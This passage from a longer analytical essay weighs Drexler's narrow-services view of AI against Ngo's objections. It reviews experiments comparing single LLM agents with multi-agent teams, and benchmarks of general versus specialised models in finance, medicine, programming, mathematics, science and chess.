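Averaging the two forecasts limits the error, but it can produce a forecast that neither trend supports. If the old trend leads to a score of 8% and the new one to 32%, a forecast of 20% will be wrong whichever trend continues. Giving each outcome its own probability would have been more informative, and choosing those probabilities required asking why progress had sped up.

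## Whether complex work can be split into narrow tasks

In their 2019 exchange, Shah and Ngo disagreed about precedents but agreed that the crux was decomposability, or how far a complex job can be split into separate tasks with simple connections between them. If most difficult work can be split this way, a collection of narrow services could do it. Otherwise, something has to understand most of the job at once, which favours a broad system.

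### An engineering design and an essay

Drexler uses engineering design as an example of a job that splits well. His design service has several parts:

1. A conversational interface turns the client's words, sketches and gestures into an informal description of the product.
2. Another component turns that description into formal specifications, and revises them as the client refines the objectives.
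3. The core of the system proposes designs, simulates them, scores them against the specifications and tries again.
4. A library keeps earlier designs for later projects to build on.

The part that simulates designs needs the specifications but not the conversation that led to them. Drexler expects real systems to divide the work further, because designing a computer chip takes different methods from designing an aircraft's structure. He points out that human engineers organise design in the same general way, and that a single system would still have to do all the same tasks internally.

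The example rests on the claim that organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations are areas of knowledge that depend little on one another, so different people can learn them separately, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit.

Drexler is right that the steps exist whoever carries them out, but this doesn't show that separate systems would do them best. The example also works only as far as the specifications capture what the client wants. Simulations often show that a requirement was a mistake, and each time the separate systems have to exchange more information.

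Ngo's counterexample in *Comments on CAIS* is the task of writing that essay. Most of the time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading. The impression drew on a wide range of background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services could share the task of understanding a high-level idea, or how one service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote the essay.

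People do divide up this kind of work. A magazine article may have a writer, an editor and a fact-checker, but each of them usually reads the whole article. So jobs like Ngo's can be divided among people who each understand more than their own part. We can't tell from his example how much of the world's work is like essay writing and how much is like his opponent's design office.

Ngo accepted that advanced AI might have modules. He objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others. In his view, people aren't smart enough to know the best way to organise thinking, so systems that learn their own internal connections will outcompete those whose connections people design. Drexler's report allows for components that are distinct but deeply integrated, like the experts inside Google's translation network. But as Ngo reasonably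 answered, if a service doesn't need a specific, known task, each lobe of the human brain could count as a service. Learned connections make a modular system more competitive, but also more like a single system.

### What a message leaves out

Information theory gives Ngo's worry about the essay a precise form. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compare one AI agent with a team whose members pass messages. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that a team would produce from *C*. Then

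*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. An agent that sees only *M* can't recover what the messages left out. In Ngo's case, *C* is his whole impression of Drexler's ideas and *M* is whatever summary he could hand to a separate writer.

The inequality favours a single agent only if that agent makes good use of *C*, and language models often miss facts in long texts. If an agent is in effect working from a degraded version of *C*, a well-organised set of messages may contain more of the relevant information. The inequality also does not cover new information. Ten agents that each read different documents can take in more than would fit in one agent's context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once.

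Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that need a chain of facts, such as where the wife of a certain film's director was born. Each team had the same total number of tokens for thinking as the single agent. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, a DeepSeek model working alone correctly answered 38.3% of one set of four-step questions, while the best team answered 33.2%. The result is evidence against dividing this kind of work, but it doesn't cover specialised models, because the team members were copies of the same general model.

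### Parallel and sequential work

Lost information does more harm when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a handover between agents preserves everything important 95% of the time. A job with ten handovers in a row then goes right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If ten agents instead work in parallel and each reports once, about 95% of the parts should be right.

Web research can often be split into searches that run in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and sends out several subagents to search at the same time, each with its own context window. With Claude Opus 4 leading and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 searching, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P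 500. The system found the answers by dividing the work among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Anthropic's single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams of agents about 15 times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure information, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the teams' advantage may therefore have come from doing more computation, although dividing the work let them use so many tokens effectively. Anthropic also warned that teams were poorly suited to jobs with many parts that depend on each other or a lot of shared context, and that most programming had fewer parts that could be done in parallel than research did.

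A more controlled experiment supports that warning. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They matched the computing budgets and gave every system the same tools. The table compares the average success rates of a single agent and a team under a coordinator.

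| Work | One agent | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks with many software tools | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

In the financial work, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. The steps of the Minecraft task had to be done in order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. The recipe took no time to look up and every agent could see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary. At Minecraft,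 all four kinds of team that Kim and colleagues tried did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Across all six kinds of work, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between finance and Minecraft mainly to how well each task can be split up, since the two scored almost the same on their measure of complexity. But the single agent was also much better at Minecraft, which left a team less room to help. They estimate from a statistical model that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The web and command-line tasks help separate these explanations. Single agents failed at about two-thirds of both, yet a coordinated team did barely better on one and worse on the other, so room for improvement is evidently not enough for a team to help.

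If the 45% threshold holds up, teams will be worthwhile for fewer of today's jobs as general models improve. People may then give teams harder jobs, so the threshold doesn't imply that teams will disappear.

Coordination costs also limit a team's size. The coordinated teams achieved about a third as many successes per token as single agents. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, grew roughly as

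turns ≈ 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

where *n* is the number of agents. By this formula, going from three agents to six raises the number of turns from about 24 to 69. With a fixed budget, each agent soon has little left for its own reasoning, and they put the practical limit at three or four agents.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a higher figure for building web applications, where token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. But total token use kept rising as the team grew, and tokens per agent is a poor measure of value because agents with little to do also use few tokens.

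### Coordinating the parts

Ngo objected that the dispatcher would need a broad understanding of the world to combine services for new tasks. This objection applies even if every service works well. He added that the dispatcher might have to carry out and monitor plans over very long periods. Shah replied, as Ngo had expected Drexler to, that the dispatcher could itself consist of bounded services.

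Drexler's report partly supports this reply. He argues that the knowledge needed to manage work across several fields has only limited overlap with the knowledge used inside each field. The manager of a chemical plant needs to know what the chemists and accountants can deliver, but doesn't have to do their jobs. Separate services could also allocate resources, manage projects and review competing proposals. Shah added that a service can have broad understanding, as Drexler's ideal translator does. Shah thus keeps coordination within Drexler's model but concedes Ngo's point about breadth.

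Splitting coordination into narrow tasks should work well for familiar jobs, because people can settle the procedure in advance. With an unfamiliar job, something first has to decide what the parts are, which takes some understanding of the whole job.

When the lead agent in Anthropic's system gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The developers taught the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Neither side of the 2019 debate had discussed this arrangement, in which a general model writes the specifications for each new job in ordinary language. People no longer have to specify every connection, but the system depends on a coordinator that understands the whole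 request.

The coordinator can sometimes be less capable than the agents it directs. On the web-search task, Kim and colleagues found that strong subagents mattered more than a strong coordinator. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator directing strong subagents scored 42%, compared with 32% when every agent was strong. *Dr. MAS* (2026), which describes a method for training teams by reinforcement learning, reports a result closer to the opposite. A team with a 7-billion-parameter coordinator and 3-billion-parameter models searching and answering performed almost as well as a team of 7-billion-parameter models, and cost 41.8% less.

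These results probably depend on the task and on how the developers trained the agents. Even the weak coordinators were general language models, so neither experiment tests Ngo's claim that a coordinator needs breadth.

### Copies or specialists?

A team of specialists can beat a single general system for two reasons, which are easier to see if the comparison includes a team of copies of the general system. If *S* is the score at equal cost, then

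*S*(specialists) − *S*(single) = [*S*(copies) − *S*(single)] + [*S*(specialists) − *S*(copies)]

The gain from dividing the work is the difference between the copies and the single system, and the gain from using specialised models is the difference between the specialists and the copies. Only the second gain supports the view that task-specific systems will remain dominant. The agents in Anthropic's system and in the main experiments by Kim and colleagues were general models with different instructions, so their results reflect the gain from dividing the work.

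Those instructions may not add much skill. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, gave three copies of a model the roles of planner, executor and reviewer and set them competition mathematics and science problems. They then replaced the roles with the same instruction for all three. The agents largely stopped specialising, but their first answers were no less accurate. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) similarly reports that agents given professional titles did no better than agents given no role.

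In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the team with roles corrected fewer mistakes because it got less feedback. It could submit answers to an evaluator that knew the solution and gave hints, but only if the reviewer approved, and cautious reviewers often refused. In one follow-up, forcing the team to submit an answer in every round raised the share of mistakes it corrected from 19.8% to 61.3%. Few real jobs have an evaluator that knows the answer, so a cautious reviewer may be more useful in most real work than in this experiment.

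Yang and colleagues also tried an interface much like those Ngo criticised. They required each agent to fill in a fixed form, and the planner's form had no space for an answer. This enforced the division of labour, and the teams corrected more of their mistakes. But between 8% and 17% of the runs ran out of attempts before finishing, so overall accuracy didn't improve. The result fits Ngo's view of interfaces that people specify, although a better form might have improved accuracy.

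Fewer experiments combine models that are really different. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams drawn from 23 models, including four that specialised in science, on difficult science questions. The teams sent each question to the most suitable model, took a majority vote, or had another model judge the answers. Adding models nearly always made the results worse, and most teams did worse than their best member. Teams of models from the same family did best. Voting on five of its own answers raised the best single model's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 29.4% to 32.2%, but voting made the results worse for nearly all the mixed teams.

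The physics and chemistry specialists did worse than a general model even in their own subjects, though all three were built on the same small Llama model. The few questions that only a specialist could answer were spread across all subjects.

This suggests that a collection of specialists may not be good at everything its members trained for. However, the specialists were small. Each model also answered whole questions, so the experiment tested how well a system can choose among models, not whether specialists can each do part of a larger job.

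Kim and colleagues ran a preliminary test of 13 mixed teams, in which different models shared a job. The mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. Mixed teams whose members worked as equals gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. But the models differed in general ability and developer, and none specialized in one part of the work.

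Other evidence favours mixing models. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes X-MAS, a system whose mixed teams did significantly better than uniform ones in both general reasoning and specialised fields. The survey concludes that mixed capabilities "consistently enhance" teams. "Consistently" is too strong given the results from Marjanović and from Kim, but mixing clearly can help when someone chooses the models well.

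Developers may also get the benefits of different roles without a team of agents. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) describes a method that adds a combination of vectors to a model's internal activity, so that one model draws on several kinds of expertise in a single response. The method outperformed other single-agent methods and was more efficient than a team because it didn't need agents to exchange messages. The labour is still divided in a sense, but within one general model.

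### General capability from a network of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes that general capability may first arise from a network of less general agents. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI" and defines AGI as a system that can do any task that people routinely do. No single agent in the network would meet this standard, but the agents would have complementary skills and pass each task to whichever was best suited to it.

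Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. A coordinating agent assigns a second agent to search for news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then combines the results. They expect costs to encourage such networks, because the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks. They think general capability could build up gradually as agents gain skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. It might also emerge without a central coordinator, if agents can find one another and buy or borrow skills.

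They suggest recognising patchwork AGI by whether a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. This standard is useful because it is stricter than asking whether a team scores higher than a single agent. In the finance test by Kim and colleagues, the team did much better, but single agents still completed 34.9% of the tasks. The agents in the example also differ mainly in their tools, so one general model with search, document and programming tools might write the whole report.

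The proposal resembles Drexler's account but doesn't depend on specialised models. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents may be copies of a single base model, so their forecast could come true even if nearly every agent runs on one of a few general models.

The forecast is easy to satisfy in one respect, because a network that includes the best single agent could pass every task to it. With perfect delegation, the network would never be less capable than its best member. The experiments by Marjanović and colleagues show that real delegation can fall well short of this. It is also unclear how long a network's advantage would last. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues observed that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours, but Todd's review records that AI was completing most tasks of that length by April 2026. As single agents improve, they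 take over jobs that once needed a network, although those improvements also make networks more capable.

### A test that could separate the views

A better experiment would compare four systems on the same jobs, with the same tools and the same total running cost:

- one general model working alone;
- a team of copies of that model with different instructions;
- a team of separately trained specialists under a general coordinator;
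- the same specialists, with the coordination divided among narrow services.

Some of the jobs should be easy to split, such as researching fifty companies. Others should require keeping one overall impression in mind throughout, such as writing a long critique of an unfamiliar theory. All should be new to the developers, so that nobody can work out the best division in advance. The developers should also report the cost of training the specialists, since it may be high even if they are cheap to run.

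If Drexler's 2019 account is right, the specialists should beat the copies on most jobs, and dividing the coordination should do little harm. If Ngo's argument is right, the single model will do best on the critique, and the system with divided coordination will struggle most with unfamiliar jobs. If the copies match the specialists on every job, complex work may well be divisible, but the result would give developers no reason to build narrow models for it. The important jobs for patchwork AGI are those that a team can do reliably but that the single model and every individual specialist fail at.

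Researchers should repeat the experiment with each new generation of general models, keeping the jobs the same and updating the specialists. If Shah is right that integrated systems will eventually overtake collections of services, any lead the specialists have should shrink each time.

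## Test results for general and specialised models on the same tasks

Researchers have often tested general and specialised models on the same tasks, and general models now lead in most work with text, computer code and mathematics. Specialised models still have a clear lead in chess and in many tasks that involve measurements, networks or physical structures. Few of these tests compare models of equal size, age and running cost, so the results usually show which system was better at the time but only sometimes show whether specialising helped.

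### Finance

BloombergGPT, a 2023 language model from the financial data company Bloomberg, was an early attempt to build a model specialised for a whole field. Bloomberg trained the 50-billion-parameter model on a mixture of financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of that year, and of small models that other researchers had each trained for a single task.

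The last row of the table gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1 scores, which combine precision *P* (how many of the model's answers are right) and recall *R* (how many of the right answers it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Model trained for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of financial news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
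| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of these four tasks, but the small single-task models beat GPT-4 at classifying headlines and finding names. A single-task model also scored higher than GPT-4, 56.3 to 46.9, at identifying how two entities in a company filing are related.

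The best program for finding names was a highly specialised one that scored 82.7 after training on documents much like those in the test. The same method scored 17.2 after training on general text. GPT-4 scored 56.7 with 20 examples in its prompt.

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT, which shows that a model specialised for a whole field can lose to a larger general model, even while models specialised for single tasks still outperform the general one. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger, so the result doesn't show that financial training was useless.

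### Medicine

Med-PaLM 2, Google's medically tuned version of its general model PaLM 2, had one of the best scores in 2023 on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, beat it using GPT-4 and a prompting method called Medprompt. They worked mostly at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Medprompt has three steps:

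1. GPT-4 answers the exam's practice questions and writes out its reasoning. The method keeps only the examples it got right.
2. For each new question, a search finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times with the choices in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five ordinary examples and 90.2% with Medprompt, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2. Medprompt called the model five times per question, while Med-PaLM 2 used up to 44 calls. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with examples of its own reasoning and 83.8% with examples that clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2.

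Medprompt still drew on medical practice questions, but it put them in the prompt instead of using them to train the model. The method itself isn't specific to medicine, and it improved GPT-4's scores about as much on eight other exams, in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing.

A June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* repeated the comparison with products that doctors use. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, researchers tested three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, against two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. On 500 exam questions, the general models scored between 90.2% and 97.4%, and the clinical tools scored 89.6% and 88.4%. On HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians, the general models scored between 77 and 88 out of 100, and the clinical tools scored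 about 62. Twelve clinicians also judged answers to 100 real queries from physicians, without knowing which system had written each answer. They preferred the general models on most questions and rated the clinical tools about as highly as Google's AI search summaries.

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its system to power their own medical AI. The researchers stand by the study and say they made the required disclosures. Peer reviewers had also objected that general models may have seen the exam questions and answers in training, so the researchers added the 100 real queries. In a later preprint, OpenEvidence outperformed the general models, but the company had helped to collect the data and paid the physicians who judged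 the answers.

The blinded judgements are the best evidence in this dispute, although an outside researcher told Spichak that clinicians may favour general models for their fluent writing. The study compares products rather than training methods. The developers of the two clinical tools have not disclosed their base models, so these specialised products may be built on general models.

Specialised models have come top in some smaller medical tests. Experts who didn't know which system they were rating gave *GastroGPT*, a model customised for gastroenterology, an average of 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, compared with 5.6 to 7.8 for general models. In *Battle of the Bots*, the medical tool OpenEvidence and Microsoft's general assistant Copilot scored highest among 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections.

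A test from November 2026 suggests that multiple-choice scores overstate the ability of specialised medical models. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 14 models 3,076 medical questions. Google's MedGemma 27B, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, answered 84.7% correctly and beat two general models with at least 400 billion parameters each. But without the multiple-choice options, average accuracy across all the models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two MedGemma models had the largest drops. Medical training had made these two models strong for their size, but their scores depended more on seeing the possible answers than the other models' scores did.

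### Programming

OpenAI's report *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a model specialised for a programming contest with the general model that followed it. The specialised model, o1-ioi, began as o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI gave it extra training in programming, then added a hand-designed strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students.

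The strategy split each problem into its scored parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. It ran the programs on random inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI also measured o1-ioi on simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
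| o1 with extra programming training | 1807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with its full strategy | 2214 |
| o3, without a hand-designed strategy | 2724 |

Specialisation clearly worked, since it raised o1's rating by 541 points. But o3, the next general model, came out another 510 points ahead. Under the Elo system, which chess also uses, a player with a lead of *d* points has an expected score of

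1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If Codeforces ratings work the same way, a 510-point lead gives o3 an expected score of about 95% against o1-ioi.

At the IOI itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points, near the middle of the human field. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions, and o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI generated only 1,024 programs per problem with o3 and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce.

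The comparison in these figures is uneven, because o3 had much more reinforcement learning and may have used more compute per attempt. But it had learned to do some of what the engineers had designed by hand. For example, it would write a slow, simple program and use it to check a faster one. It also did much better than o1 at fixing faults in real software, where a strategy built for the IOI would be of little use.

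Hand-designed strategies can still help a weaker general model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) report a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups, much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi.

In late 2026 the strongest programming systems are general models, though small specialised models can handle some of their routine tasks. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026), an O'Reilly article, gives the example of Terminus-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. A larger model can hand its command-line work to Terminus-4B, which saves computing power without making the whole system less capable.

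### Mathematics

In mathematics, the change took a year. Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problems, and AlphaProof handled all the others. AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, the board-game program. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

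Very few people write mathematics in Lean, so the developers used a fine-tuned version of Gemini, Google's general model, to translate about a million ordinary problems into it. AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove them, and each proof that passed the check became training material. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* explains that for each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated millions of variants and learned from them.

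*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

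Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that an advanced version of Gemini called Deep Think had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). VentureBeat reported that it scored 35 points, worked in ordinary language and kept to the human time limit. OpenAI's model also solved five of the six problems. Both companies used general-purpose reasoning models, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, stressed that OpenAI's was not "an IMO-specific model".

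Neither model was available to the public. Gizmodo noted that public general models scored at most 13 points on the same problems, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. So in mid-2025 a general model could reach a gold-medal score only with the companies' newest methods.

The gap closed further in 2026. In July, the Chinese technology companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had scored full marks on that year's IMO problems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, NDTV reported. By September, AI had also solved nearly all of the much harder FrontierMath problems.

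Engineer News (2026) reports that AlphaProof's successor, AlphaProof Nexus, solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Computer-checked proofs are especially valuable for open problems, which have no known answer to compare with, but a general model that writes its proofs in Lean gets the same benefit.

### *The Illusion of Replacement*

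*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, August 2026) makes the most systematic argument that specialised models still matter. It reviews 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, networks, time series, images, molecules and proteins. It examines whether language models can do what specialised designs do with the structure of this data, such as the order of events or the links in a network.

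Rezaee was the only person who chose the papers, so one person's judgement could have shaped the result. As a check, Rezaee compared some of these choices with an independent rater's, using a common measure of agreement:

*κ* = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is how often the two agree and *p*_e is how often they would agree by chance. *κ* was 0.53, which is only moderate agreement. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, for example, they agreed on about 77% of the papers. The coverage is also uneven, with 21 works on networks, two on protein structure and one on code, so the conclusions are much firmer for some kinds of data than for others.

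The best experiment in the review tested forecasts of number series, such as electricity demand. Tan and colleagues took three well-known forecasting systems built around pretrained language models, and removed or replaced the language model in each. Across 13 datasets, the versions without a language model did better in most comparisons and needed up to a thousand times less computing time. Resetting the language model's parameters to random values did not make the forecasts worse. Shuffling the input hardly changed them, although forecasting depends most on the order of the data.

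This is strong evidence that the language component contributed nothing useful in those three systems. It doesn't show that current general models are bad at forecasting, since a newer model might use the numbers differently or write a forecasting program.

Networks cause a different problem, because a language model's accuracy can depend on how the network is described. Someone can describe the same five friendships by listing pairs of names, by listing each person's friends or by numbering everyone. The correct answer to a question about the network should stay the same. But when Fatemi and colleagues changed only the description, a language model's accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

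Rezaee proposes measuring this fault directly. If *x* is the data, *f*(*x*) the model's output and *π* a change that should make no difference, such as listing the same people in another order, the measure is

max_π |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*π*(*x*))|

A model that fully respects the structure scores zero. Specialised graph networks do this by design, because each point in the network combines information from its neighbours in a way that doesn't depend on their order, such as adding it up. A standard language model reads its input in sequence, so it has to learn that the order doesn't matter.

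In a companion study, the same research group fed networks to a language model through a separate learned encoder instead of as text, and accuracy rose by up to 73 points. Rezaee found the same remedy in several other fields. Protein researchers gave sequence models information about proteins' three-dimensional shape, chemists reconnected language models to tools that track the bonds in a molecule, and a group working on tables added a component for the relationships between entries. These groups shared no authors or institutions. Rezaee concludes that specialisation has moved to another part of the system instead of disappearing.

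That conclusion is well supported for the systems in the review, but it is weak evidence about whether people will use separate narrow models, because a company can build a specialised encoder into a general model, just as it can build in a mixture of experts. The finding is mainly evidence against the idea that a model needs only text and scale.

MoLFormer, a chemistry model trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters, beat specialised graph networks on several tasks. This suggests that enough data can sometimes make up for not building molecular structure into the network. But MoLFormer trained only on molecules, so its results are evidence for a general kind of network, not for a general-purpose system.

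Better scores for general models do not by themselves show that they are catching up. The quantity to watch is the gap at each scale *N*,

Δ(*N*) = *L*_general(*N*) − *L*_specialised(*N*)

where *L* is the model's error. A general model can improve every year while the gap stays the same, because the specialist improves too. Rezaee found no study that had measured this gap while enlarging both a language model and a matching specialist.

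### Proteins, weather and robots

AlphaFold is the best-known success of specialised AI in science. AlphaFold 2 predicts where a protein's atoms sit in space from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 blind test on structures that laboratories had not yet published, its median accuracy score was 92.4 out of 100. The other entrants were also specialised methods, so the result does not show how far behind a general model would come.

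In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a machine-learning model trained on about four decades of weather records, produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on one chip. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based system on 90% of 1,380 measures. Both systems were built only to predict weather, so the result compares machine learning with simulation rather than a general model with a specialised one.

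Robotics offers a more direct comparison. Also in 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from many laboratories' robots and trained shared control programs, or policies, on them. Where a laboratory had little data of its own, the shared policy succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratory's own method. Where there was plenty of data for one robot, a policy trained only on that robot did better than a shared policy of the same size, and only a much larger shared model could compete. Similarly, Longpre and colleagues found that larger models lost less performance from learning many languages at once. The robotics results are three years old, and the best robot policies have changed since.

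### Chess

In chess, the specialist has a large lead. According to the personal site fungiboletus, Stockfish was rated above 3,700 in spring 2025, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating is 2,882. By the Elo formula, Stockfish's expected score against Carlsen at his peak would be about 99%. This is a rough estimate because engines and people mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions.

General language models play chess far worse than the chess engine Stockfish. Rosenblat describes ChatGPT and its competitors making illegal moves within a few turns. They search fewer moves than an engine, but the chat format also accounts for some of this weakness. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) discusses an older OpenAI model that played much better than most newer ones. That model was built to continue text, and presenting the game as a chat seems to have hurt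 the others.

Rosenblat treats chess as one case of a wider pattern and lists other small specialised models that have beaten large ones. One with 4 billion parameters beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests of online research, and another beat the GPT-5 series in a few kinds of negotiation, such as bargaining over a salary. Rosenblat chose these examples to show that small specialists can win, and they do show that, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

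### Broad models that are not language models

TabPFN is hard to classify as general or specialised. It uses tables of data to make predictions, such as which customers will repay a loan. Its developers trained it on a huge number of artificial tables, so it learned to find patterns in tables generally. A user gives it a new table with some answers filled in, and it predicts the missing ones without further training. On small tables it beat the decision-tree methods that people usually use. It also matched automated systems that try out and tune many models, and was 230 times as fast.

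TabPFN is quite general by the practical test of narrowness, because moving it from loans to hospital records takes almost no work. It can also forecast time series if the data is prepared somewhat first. But it can't write a letter or explain its prediction to the customer. It would probably be at level 2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, as a system for a set of related tasks.

Language models have an advantage over methods such as decision trees when a table contains only a few completed examples, because they can use what they learned in training about loans or hospitals. With more examples, decision trees overtake them while using much less computation. Language models' success on well-known tables can also be misleading, since the answers may have been in their training data.

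In *Building an AI Polymath* (2026), the astrophysicist Shirley Ho argues for one model that learns from telescopes, medical scanners, sensors and simulations across all the natural sciences. She thinks specialised systems such as AlphaFold have left science with "fragmented genius". She expects what a model learns in one field to help it in others because different fields share the same laws. Energy is conserved in both a star and a fusion reactor, and similar equations describe the flow of blood and of air.

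Ho also proposes a fair test of the idea. Researchers would train one model on field A and then field B, and another on field B alone with the same total computing power. If the first does better at B, knowledge has transferred. In early tests, training on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved models of fluids in aerodynamics and astrophysics. Ho doesn't say by how much, and all of these subjects involve fluids, so the results are weak evidence that one model could also learn chemistry and medicine without losing accuracy.

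Ho and Rezaee disagree about how much structure designers need to build into models. Ho notes that large models have recently learned physical laws and symmetries from data alone, and thinks the right balance "may surprise us all". Rezaee expects the advantage of built-in structure to grow as tasks become more complex, and proposes testing this on artificial problems whose complexity researchers can control. Even if Ho is right, her polymath would have to learn from scientific measurements as well as text, and she accepts that those measurements are scattered and stored in incompatible formats.

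### Why the results differ

Rezaee argues that language models do well when text preserves the structure a task depends on. A legal argument loses nothing when written down, but a list of coordinates is a clumsy way to describe a folded protein. This explains much of the evidence, but not the results for chess, where standard notation records a game perfectly. It also doesn't explain why small models beat GPT-4 at classifying headlines, which are already text.

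The amount of training data available for a task explains much of the remaining difference in results. AlphaZero could generate unlimited chess games by playing itself, GraphCast had decades of weather records, and the headline classifier had labelled headlines. Each model could learn nearly everything it needed from its own task and had little to gain from text about other tasks. On tabular data, specialised models overtake language models as the number of training examples grows.

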